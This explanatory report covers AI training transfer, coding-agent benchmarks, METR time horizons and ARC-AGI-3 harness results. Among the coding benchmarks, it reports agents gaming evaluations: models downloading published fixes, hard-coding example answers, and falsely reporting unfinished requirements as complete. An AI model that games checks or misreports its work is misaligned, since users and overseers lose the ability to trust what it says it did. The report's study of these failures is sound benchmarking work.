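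The copy trained on mathematics improved from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, although it had seen almost no programming problems. This would suggest strong transfer from mathematics to code if the copy trained on chat had not also reached 82.3%. On MATH500, the chat copy scored 79.2% and the mathematics copy 79.8%, so the subject of the training explains very little of these gains. The chat requests covered many topics and may have included some mathematics or code, but the chat training never checked the model's answers against correct ones.

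Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting. This is probably because a freshly pretrained model uses its abilities poorly, and almost any sensible reinforcement learning helps it use them. Models trained on mathematics still did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7% for models trained on chat.

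Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to chat, was much weaker. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to open-ended requests with those of another model, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons, the copy trained on mathematics won 29.9%, and the copy trained on chat won 61.2%. Training on mathematics therefore improved the model's conversation, but its replies still lacked much of what people want.

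A stronger teacher can also make transfer look larger than it is. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models wrote their own answers and learned from a teacher model's corrections. Models trained only on code or science questions generally improved at mathematics too, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. The models had picked up the teacher's mathematical skill from its corrections on other subjects. If a developer uses a strong model to write or correct coding exercises, later gains in mathematics may come from that model rather than from the coding.

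The results of an experiment with office work are harder to explain as an improvement in answering short questions. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training an agent on 363 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and browsers, none of which involved software engineering. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), from the same group, reports that the agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers note that both kinds of work require an agent to keep track of a long task whose state keeps changing. The result shows skill carrying over from office work to programming, but the reverse might not be true.

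### Explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation is that training on code and mathematics teaches models habits useful elsewhere, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and backtracking after a mistake. *D-COT* (2026) supports this idea with evidence from outside mathematics. Training small models on structured reasoning about cybersecurity incidents and supply chains improved their answers to academic science questions, although the subjects hardly overlapped. The researchers conclude that the models learned how to organise their reasoning, but better use of existing knowledge could also explain the gain.

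Habits learned from mathematical training can spread to other subjects even when they are useless there. Solutions in mathematical training data often put the final answer in a box. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a model trained on such examples rarely boxed its answers to other questions, but boxed 94.5% of them when the training text also stated a reason for boxing. A habit's appearance in a new subject is therefore poor evidence that it helps there. To show that checking causes the gain, researchers would need to suppress checking in the trained model and see whether the gain disappears.

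*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to test which property of code improves a model's reasoning, by removing whitespace from the training programs, shuffling their comments, or rewriting them as pseudocode or flowcharts. If pseudocode improves reasoning as much as working code does, the benefit comes from the ordered steps and not from exact syntax.

Training on code can also improve a model's answers to problems that are not about code without changing how it reasons. Asked how many ways there are to make change for a pound, a model can write a short program that counts them, and the harness can run it. A model can do the same with some puzzle games. Taking away the ability to run programs would test for this effect, because an advantage that came from running them would vanish, while one that came from better reasoning habits would remain. Writing programs also helps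 only with problems that someone can state precisely enough to compute, so it would do little for a question about a colleague's motives.

Narrow training can erase other skills. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and a mathematics reward doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at, say, writing emails. If this explanation is right, losses should grow as the model moves further from the original, and mixing in other tasks should prevent them. There is evidence for the second prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that mixed training usually matched or beat training on one domain. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and kept the same reward model, the MATH500 score hardly changed (78.6% against 78.8%), while the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.3% to 54.0%.

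To test Cheng and colleagues' idea about pretraining, researchers have to control what a model sees from the beginning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this with artificial problems built from known elementary operations. With the same amount of computing, adding a stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on hard unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.

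The most informative experiment on code would be to train separate copies of several unrelated base models on programming, on chat, and on a mixture of the two, with the same number of prompts. Each copy would then be tested with and without the ability to run programs. Yin and colleagues came close to this design, but they didn't train any copies mainly on programming, so their results don't show what practice at coding would add to the general improvement.

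## From passing tests to finishing software work

Coding agents have finished some very large jobs, mostly ones where an existing program or manual defined the right result. In one of the largest, reported in July 2026, agents took 11 days to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Porting means rewriting a program for another programming language or platform. The Bun port came to 535,496 lines, or almost 49,000 a day.

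The port is strong evidence that agents can finish a huge job. Like the restructuring Karpathy described, it is weaker evidence that they can decide what to build. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 1,300 hours to read the new code, so anyone who trusts it is probably relying mainly on tests.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, told a group of agents to build a version of the database SQLite in the language Rust. Cursor gave them SQLite's 835-page manual but withheld the source code, the existing tests and internet access. Every configuration of its newest system passed all of a test suite that the agents didn't know existed, which contained millions of database queries.

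Cursor ran this test itself. SQLite's source code is public, so the models may have seen it in training. Few customers could supply 835 pages of precise description. People also did much of the organising. They split the agents into planners that divide up the work and workers that write the code, and they built a new system for combining the agents' changes. An earlier version of the swarm had got stuck when those changes conflicted.

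In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the main copy of a project) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. In September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The two percentages cover different work, but they suggest that people still direct much of what Claude writes.

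### How SWE-bench scores a repair

The best-known test of repository repair is SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports from open-source projects. The agent receives a report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the files). The scoring software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing. The repair counts only if every test in both groups passes.

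In the earlier example, invoices show the wrong date for customers in Japan. A fail-to-pass test would create an invoice for a customer in Tokyo and check its date. The pass-to-pass tests would check invoices for other countries, tax calculations and everything else the project already tests. An agent whose fix corrected the date for Tokyo but made it wrong for London would get no credit.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that human reviewers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the set and said the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The auditors looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test can reject a correct solution because it requires a new function to have a name that the problem report never mentions.

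That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that scores above 84% must have passed some problems whose tests reject correct work. It may have guessed what the tests required or reproduced the original fix from its training data, since OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Above 84%, a higher score is not clear evidence of better programming.

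Scale Labs designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid these problems. The benchmark applies the same scoring rule to larger and more varied projects, and human experts write a list of requirements for each task. To reduce contamination, it uses private code from start-ups and public code under licences that Scale Labs expects to keep it out of commercial training data. Leading models at first solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, but newer models have since scored higher. OpenAI also audited this benchmark in 2026.

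Licences cannot stop an agent from looking up the answer while it works. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a related benchmark that draws on the same projects, reported in July 2026 that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to do this by downloading the published fixes, searching the project's history for them, or reading the source files of installed packages. Scale Labs changed the tasks to prevent it. A score earned this way no longer measures the ability to write a fix, although a programmer at work would be right to look for an existing one.

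### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need much less time, or more.

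To find the horizon, METR records how long people take on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

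Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls each time t doubles.

METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, imply a success rate of about 64% on eight-hour tasks. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. Taking the 50% horizon as 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 3.1 to 16 hours takes log₂(16/3.1) = 2.37 doublings, so the log-odds of success fall by β = 1.386/2.37 = 0.585 with each doubling. An eight-hour task is one doubling shorter than 16 hours, so its predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−0.585)) ≈ 0.64.

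A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would fail more than a third of the tasks that take a person an eight-hour working day. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the model's true success rate may be somewhat higher. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the model would complete about 69% of eight-hour tasks.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs shorter tasks and enough longer ones that the model fails. When a model completes many of the longest tasks available, that 50% point lies at or beyond the edge of the data. A few lucky successes, or a slightly different assumption about the curve's shape, could then move the estimate by many hours.

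The time horizon also depends on the kind of task, and may be quite different outside software. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. A day's work in an office often begins with finding out what somebody wants, so 64% is probably too optimistic for that kind of work.

### Three tests of larger jobs

In autumn 2026, three benchmarks tested agents on work closer to delivering a product. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan et al., 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of its 101 assignments involves a different real open-source project. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and must collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. It then writes the code, and hidden tests check the result.

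According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the reference solution to an assignment adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average. The handoff note has about 200 words, and the requirements it leaves out are spread among six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to finish.

The two best models passed most of the tests for new functions but finished very few assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of these tests and finished eight of the 101 assignments, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and finished seven. None of the other nine models finished more than one.

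These results are consistent with METR's, although both include a figure of eight hours. In SWE-CoWork, eight hours is the agent's time limit, and a person would probably need much longer to add 3,000 lines to an unfamiliar project. On Mythos Preview's curve, a success rate of 8% would correspond to tasks of about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. That is far outside the range METR trusts, and Mythos Preview is a different model, but the estimate suggests that task length could explain part of the low completion rate.

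In October 2026, researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities released Co-Design Bench, which tests changes to existing applications. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), the researchers began with 37,463 requests from 26,314 real coding sessions. They concentrated on sessions in which the user visibly struggled, for example by rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's changes by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks from these and wrote 2,331 hidden criteria for judging the results.

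GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on average and finished 26.4% of the tasks, the best result among ten models. Claude Opus 5 came second, with 66.1% and 18.3%. The researchers selected tasks for difficulty, so Astra probably fails fewer than 73.6% of ordinary requests.

Failures on Co-Design Bench tend to cluster in the same tasks. Tasks have an average of 2,331/273 = 8.54 criteria. If Astra met each criterion independently with a probability of 69.9%, it would finish only about 0.699^8.54 = 4.7% of the tasks. It finished more than five times as many, so it must have got some tasks entirely right and missed many criteria in others. Short checklists are easier to complete, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all. Even if half the tasks had three criteria and half had 14, Astra would finish only about 17% of them if its failures were independent.

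The breadth of a task seems to be one reason models fail at it. Astra finished 41% of the tasks that asked for local changes, which often came with instructions in images, recordings or documents, but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated changes across a repository. All ten models also did worse on tasks that combined three or four categories of change than on tasks that involved one or two.

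The third benchmark, from *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent had to build a complete new agent from a written description. One such agent had to translate scientific PDFs, and another had to prove mathematical theorems. The coding agent could check its work on two example cases and submit improved versions. Wang and colleagues then ran the final version on six unseen cases, some of which tested requirements that were in the description but not in the examples.

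Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. One had the answers to its two examples written into its code. This is the same problem as weak tests, except that the coding agent had a written description that included the requirements its examples did not cover.

The figure of 9.9 needs some caution because it covers only eleven of the 50 attempts to build a new agent, though the average for all 50 was also low, at 11.2. The tests did not include any Claude model or GPT-6 Astra. Results also varied a great deal between attempts. On one task that extended an existing agent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 under the same conditions. A repeat of the ten building tasks, with more time per case and a stricter description, gave averages of 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases. That drop is still large, but much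 smaller than the one from above 90 to 9.9.

### Finding out what is wanted and building it

An agent can fail an assignment because it never learned a requirement or because it didn't build something it knew about. SWE-CoWork offers the best evidence on how much each contributes, because Lei and colleagues gave two models all the requirements at the start. Astra's share of passed tests rose from 62.9% to almost 79%, which removed about 16 of the 37 percentage points it had been missing, or 43%. The other 57% remained even though Astra had all the requirements.

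A separate analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 found a similar split. Among the failed tests that the researchers could link to a particular requirement, the agent already knew the requirement in 56% of cases. The close agreement may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different models and methods. But both suggest that finding out what people want is a large part of the problem, though less than half of it.

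Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it followed up poorly. In 153 of the 450 cases where colleagues asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages on average and learned about 2% of what the colleagues knew.

Some of the remaining failures are not ordinary coding errors. In 49 of its runs, Opus 5.5 stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. An agent that overlooks a required item has a weakness that better programming alone would not correct. Cornelißen does not say how many of the failed tests came from overlooked items, so the share of true coding errors is uncertain.

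The agents in AgentSWE had a complete written description from the start, but they failed too. In eight of ten attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro to extend an existing agent, the feedback named a requirement that the work violated, and the final version still violated it. Many new agents also looked complete but did not work. In 58% of the runs that the researchers traced, the new agent failed a basic check, usually because it crashed or ran out of time. Reviewing the code alone could not identify the failures. Excluding one very weak model, the review gave an average of 44.2 points to the code of agents that scored zero and 45.8 to the code of the others.

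Telling the coding agent to test its work more thoroughly helped little. Wang and colleagues asked it to write extra test cases and run the new agent from start to finish. The average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on PDF translation and from 29.6 to 31.2 on producing presentations. With only three attempts per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Agents also misreport what they have finished. Of the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as complete in its handoff notes to the simulated company, 255 (31%) failed their tests. In AgentSWE, the coding agents' own records contradicted six of 42 final reports on new agents. All six claimed success, and none of the reports that admitted a partial failure turned out to be wrong. An agent's admission that something is missing therefore deserves more trust than its claim to be done.

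The simulated company is an imperfect guide to real ones. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all 26 colleagues, and real people might volunteer more information or forget to answer. GPT-6 Astra classified the behaviour of Opus 5.5, and Lei and colleagues describe the links between behaviour and results as exploratory. The experiment with complete requirements is more reliable because it compares test results directly and doesn't rely on a model's judgement of why an agent failed.

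### Whether all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates failure

Benchmarks that require every test to pass may give useful work no credit. If an agent builds 59 of 60 requested features correctly, a programmer might need ten minutes to add the last one, but the agent scores the same zero as one that built nothing. Such a score can also miss improvements. In SWE-CoWork, complete requirements raised the share of passed tests by about 16 points for both models but did not change the number of finished assignments.

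If most unfinished work were nearly done, however, its average score would be close to 100%. Published figures for Co-Design Bench show that Astra met all the criteria in 26.4% of tasks and an average of 69.9% of the criteria across all tasks. In the tasks it did not finish, it therefore met an average of (69.9 − 26.4)/73.6 = 59% of the criteria. The table applies the same calculation to other results, including one from Stripe's test of payment software, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*.

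| Test | Model | Average score | Finished | Average score of unfinished work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Design Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% | 59% | Arab48 |
| Co-Design Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 59% | Arab48 |
| Co-Design Bench | Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% | 48% | Arab48 |
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 7.9% | 60% | Cornelißen |
| SWE-CoWork | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 6.9% | 61% | Cornelißen |
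| Stripe Evals | All runs | 78.1% | 29.4% | 69% | Faisal |

If finished work scores 100% and each task counts equally, the average unfinished Co-Design Bench task is missing three or four of its 8.5 criteria, which is much more than a final detail. That average could still combine many near misses with some complete failures. Counting the tasks that missed only one criterion would show how common near misses are.

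AgentSWE gives partial credit on each unseen case, so the objection to all-or-nothing scoring does not apply to the tasks discussed here. Its scores were still very low. All-or-nothing scoring makes the results look worse, but the work would fall well short even with partial credit.

Unmet criteria also differ in how much they matter. menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l’IA* gives the example of a program that updates a price in a table but leaves the old total beneath it. The program might meet most of its criteria, but nobody could safely send out an invoice with the wrong total. A wrong shade of blue would also fail one criterion but would hardly matter. Neither the average score nor the completion rate reflects this difference.

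menow.fr notes that Co-Design Bench sets the request at the start and doesn't simulate every correction a user might make. In practice, a user who spots the old total can point it out, and the agent may fix it within a minute. Agents are therefore more useful than their completion rates imply, if the user notices the fault. Unreliable reports of success make faults harder to notice. A user who has to check all 826 items to find the 255 that failed saves less time than the passed tests suggest.

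To judge how bad an 8% completion rate is, we would also need to know how human engineers do under the same conditions. A good engineer with eight hours, 26 new colleagues and no chance to fix anything after delivery would probably fail some hidden tests too.

### More code and few more releases

Evidence from real software development avoids the artificial conditions of a benchmark but is harder to interpret. In research described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases (versions made available to users) by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

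If both increases applied to the same developers, their coding activity would be 2.8 times its old level and their releases 1.3 times the old number. Each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Since 180% is the upper end of the estimates, the typical ratio is probably smaller.

The benchmarks suggest that the gap exists partly because agents produce a lot of code quickly, and people then have to check it, find what is missing and decide whether it is ready. If writing code takes a third of the work on a release and becomes three times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the total time falls by only 22%. The same developers could then make about 29% more releases. These proportions are invented, but they show that an increase of 30% is compatible with very fast coding.

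Other explanations would also fit. Developers may be putting more into each release, or trying more ideas that they later discard, and the discarded work would count as activity without producing anything for users. Downloads are also hard to interpret, because people have limited time to try new software and a better version may not attract more users. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow individual changes from the first line of code to the release and record how long people spent reviewing and correcting each one.

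## Working out unfamiliar environments without instructions

The software jobs in the last section came with at least a short note about what somebody wanted. Some tests come with no instructions, so a system has to work out the task before it can do it. The best known are from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. On the foundation's newest test, the best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. The model that scored 99.9% scored only 62.7% when the software around it kept less of its earlier work.

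In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little a system needs in order to learn something new, rather than by performance on a particular task. If two people translate Portuguese equally well, the one who needed less exposure to the language has shown more intelligence in this sense. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which describes the newest test, extends this idea to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

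A test of this kind needs tasks that nobody could have practised and should rely only on knowledge that every test-taker has. The ARC tests therefore assume a few things that people understand very early in life, namely that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things move with a purpose. The designers avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

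### Two sets of puzzles

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. People take about 30 seconds per task on average. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best competition entry had reached 53.5%.

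Language models did badly at these puzzles until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. ARC Prize tested o3 in December 2024, and its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". The test is now saturated, with ten entries sharing a score of 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026.

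ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but longer chains of rules, and its tasks take people about 300 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited each entry's computing power, solved 24% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, 16 months after the test appeared, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had remained difficult for AI models for about five years until o3.

Part of this progress probably came from familiarity with the format. The foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, tasks written as grids of integers, without naming the test or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve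 them, check the answers and train on the solutions. Keeping the test items private gives little protection against this if they closely resemble the public ones.

### One game from the player's side

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, 25 public and 110 private. The private games are harder and have different rules from the public ones. The designers considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

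ARC Prize describes tu93, one of the public games, as a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player doesn't get that description. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and is told which actions are available. These may include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explain only how to reply.

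The player has to explore first, because the only way to learn what a key does is to press it. Pressing one might move a coloured block, which suggests that the block is the player's piece. Nothing moves between turns, so players can think for as long as they like and quick reactions give no advantage.

The player then has to build a model of the game, meaning a set of rules that predicts what will happen. If the block stops whenever it meets grey cells, those cells are probably walls. If another shape moves two cells whenever the player moves one, the player can work out where that shape will be three turns later.

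Most other tests leave out goal-setting. Nothing on the screen identifies an exit or a target, so the player has to guess the goal, perhaps from one cell that looks different from the rest. The player learns that the guess was right only when the level ends.

The last ability is planning, which here means finding a route that avoids the patrols and changing it when a guard does something unexpected. tu93 has nine levels. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the game works. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, so a player who passed level three by luck will probably get stuck.

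### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human score means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person finishes every game. The foundation brought almost 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they solved. Each person got one attempt per game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

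In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who played the easiest public game solved it, compared with nine of 13 for the game tu93 and two of 14 for bp35. Across all 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48% under the rules used for models. The average is presumably lower on the private games, which are harder for people too.

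These figures may understate what people can do. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the limit, so many players seem to have given up early. They had little reason to persist for $5 when they could move on to an easier game. Even so, 100% is the wrong baseline for an ordinary person, and a model that scores 30% is much closer to the average tester than the announcement implies.

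### Scoring by the number of actions

A model earns credit for each level according to how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human figure is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25% rather than 50%. The 100-action example could not occur in official tests, because the software ends a model's attempt at five times the median human count. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)² = 4%.

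Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and a model's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The weights of tu93's nine levels add up to 45. One tester completed only the first four, whose weights add up to 10, and so could have scored at most 10/45, or 22%.

Soon after launch, ARC Prize changed the human baseline and the maximum score for each level. The baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best player took, and no level could score more than 100%. But in at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky player set a baseline that others could not match by reasoning well. The baseline is now the median among people who completed the level, and a model that plays very efficiently can score up to 115% on a level. Suppose the second-best player took 20 actions and the median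 player took 30. A model that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize put the overall effect of the changes at only half a percentage point.

The higher maximum also lets extra credit on one level make up for a weak result on another in the same game. Under the new rule, a system can therefore score 100% despite doing worse than the median player on some levels, although ARC Prize says a perfect score means matching or beating that player on every level.

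The number of actions a system takes in a new game measures how much experience it needs. Reasoning steps and tool calls aren't included, so a model could write a hundred pages before each move without raising its count. This measure fits the part of Chollet's idea about learning from little experience, but it leaves out time, computation and money.

### From below 1% to a full score

When the foundation revised its paper in April 2026, the best score on the 55 private games it uses to test commercial models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

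Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 97.72% in November. On 17 November, less than eight months after the test was released, GPT-6.2 became the first to score 100%.

Skill at the earlier puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Some of this gap may come from the harness, which the results table doesn't specify for each score. But the gap suggests that inferring a rule from examples chosen by someone else is a different ability from finding out which examples to look for.

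Astra also needed less experience than people did. At its highest reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. It now finds that the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so their failures come from not understanding the game.

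People are still far more cost-efficient. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. That is more than 25 times the testers' basic pay of about $13 a game, and the testers were members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles.

### What the two harnesses keep

Both harnesses show a model the same games and accept the same actions. They differ in what remains in the model's context when it chooses its next action.

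A reasoning model produces private reasoning before each reply. OpenAI found in July 2026 that the Standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model kept only the notes it chose to write in its visible reply. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. If the model wrote "pressed left" but not that it was testing whether the patrol reacts, it would have to work out the purpose of the test again.

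The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form only the provider can read. When the record becomes too long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Neither feature contains any advice about the games, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

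| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 17.7 points over 55 games, which would be more than two standard errors even if results varied as much as possible from game to game. The gap may arise because a model with no private reasoning has to do all its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into private reasoning and disappears after each move. Comparing the length and content of the visible replies at the two settings would test this.

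The bottom row also helps separate the effects of the adapter's two features. At the "none" setting, Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from how it handles the record of the game. Preserved reasoning may matter more at other settings.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in its title, because the harness and the model both made a large difference. Constantin correctly points out that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. She is also right that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the two scores came from different harnesses. When OpenAI gave Sol the same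 two features in July, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra later scored 99.9% with them on the harder private games. But on the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra was enough to raise the private score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the test should measure. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory its provider designed for it. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use and nobody developed for the test. The Decoder reports that he also sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but he finds this acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly.

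The adapter score seems the better guide to what Astra can do, because people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move cannot. The Standard score is still useful for showing how much Astra depends on memory that other software manages. Neither score measures whether Astra would retain what it learned in one game when it plays the next, which is a separate ability.

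Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, but on bp35 it scored 0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

The example supports a weaker conclusion. Neither game is among the three named in the paper as the researchers' targets, so the Duke harness did carry over to tr87. People also found bp35 much harder: two of 14 solved it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The two results show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, so its failures in March had some other cause. They also show that a person's strategy can make a model look far more adaptable than it is. This objection applies much less to the Provider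 Adapter, which adds memory but no strategy.

### Notes and programs

Astra's notes on the Standard harness look a lot like code. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured parts, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, the model recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. It describes them as an improvised algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language.

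Astra went further when it could run programs. PRO-LONG, a harness from one of the foundation's early research partners, gives a model a sandbox (an isolated place to execute code). In tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. It added a second for combat rules when it met the guards, and a third to predict where the patrols would move. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on screen, so Astra could tell when a rule was wrong.

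Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that its own agent, using a harness based on the same research, wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, or about 29 per game. The number of games matches the public set, which the foundation considers invalid for measuring progress because anyone can prepare for it. The vendor's account of its own product is still useful for describing how these agents work.

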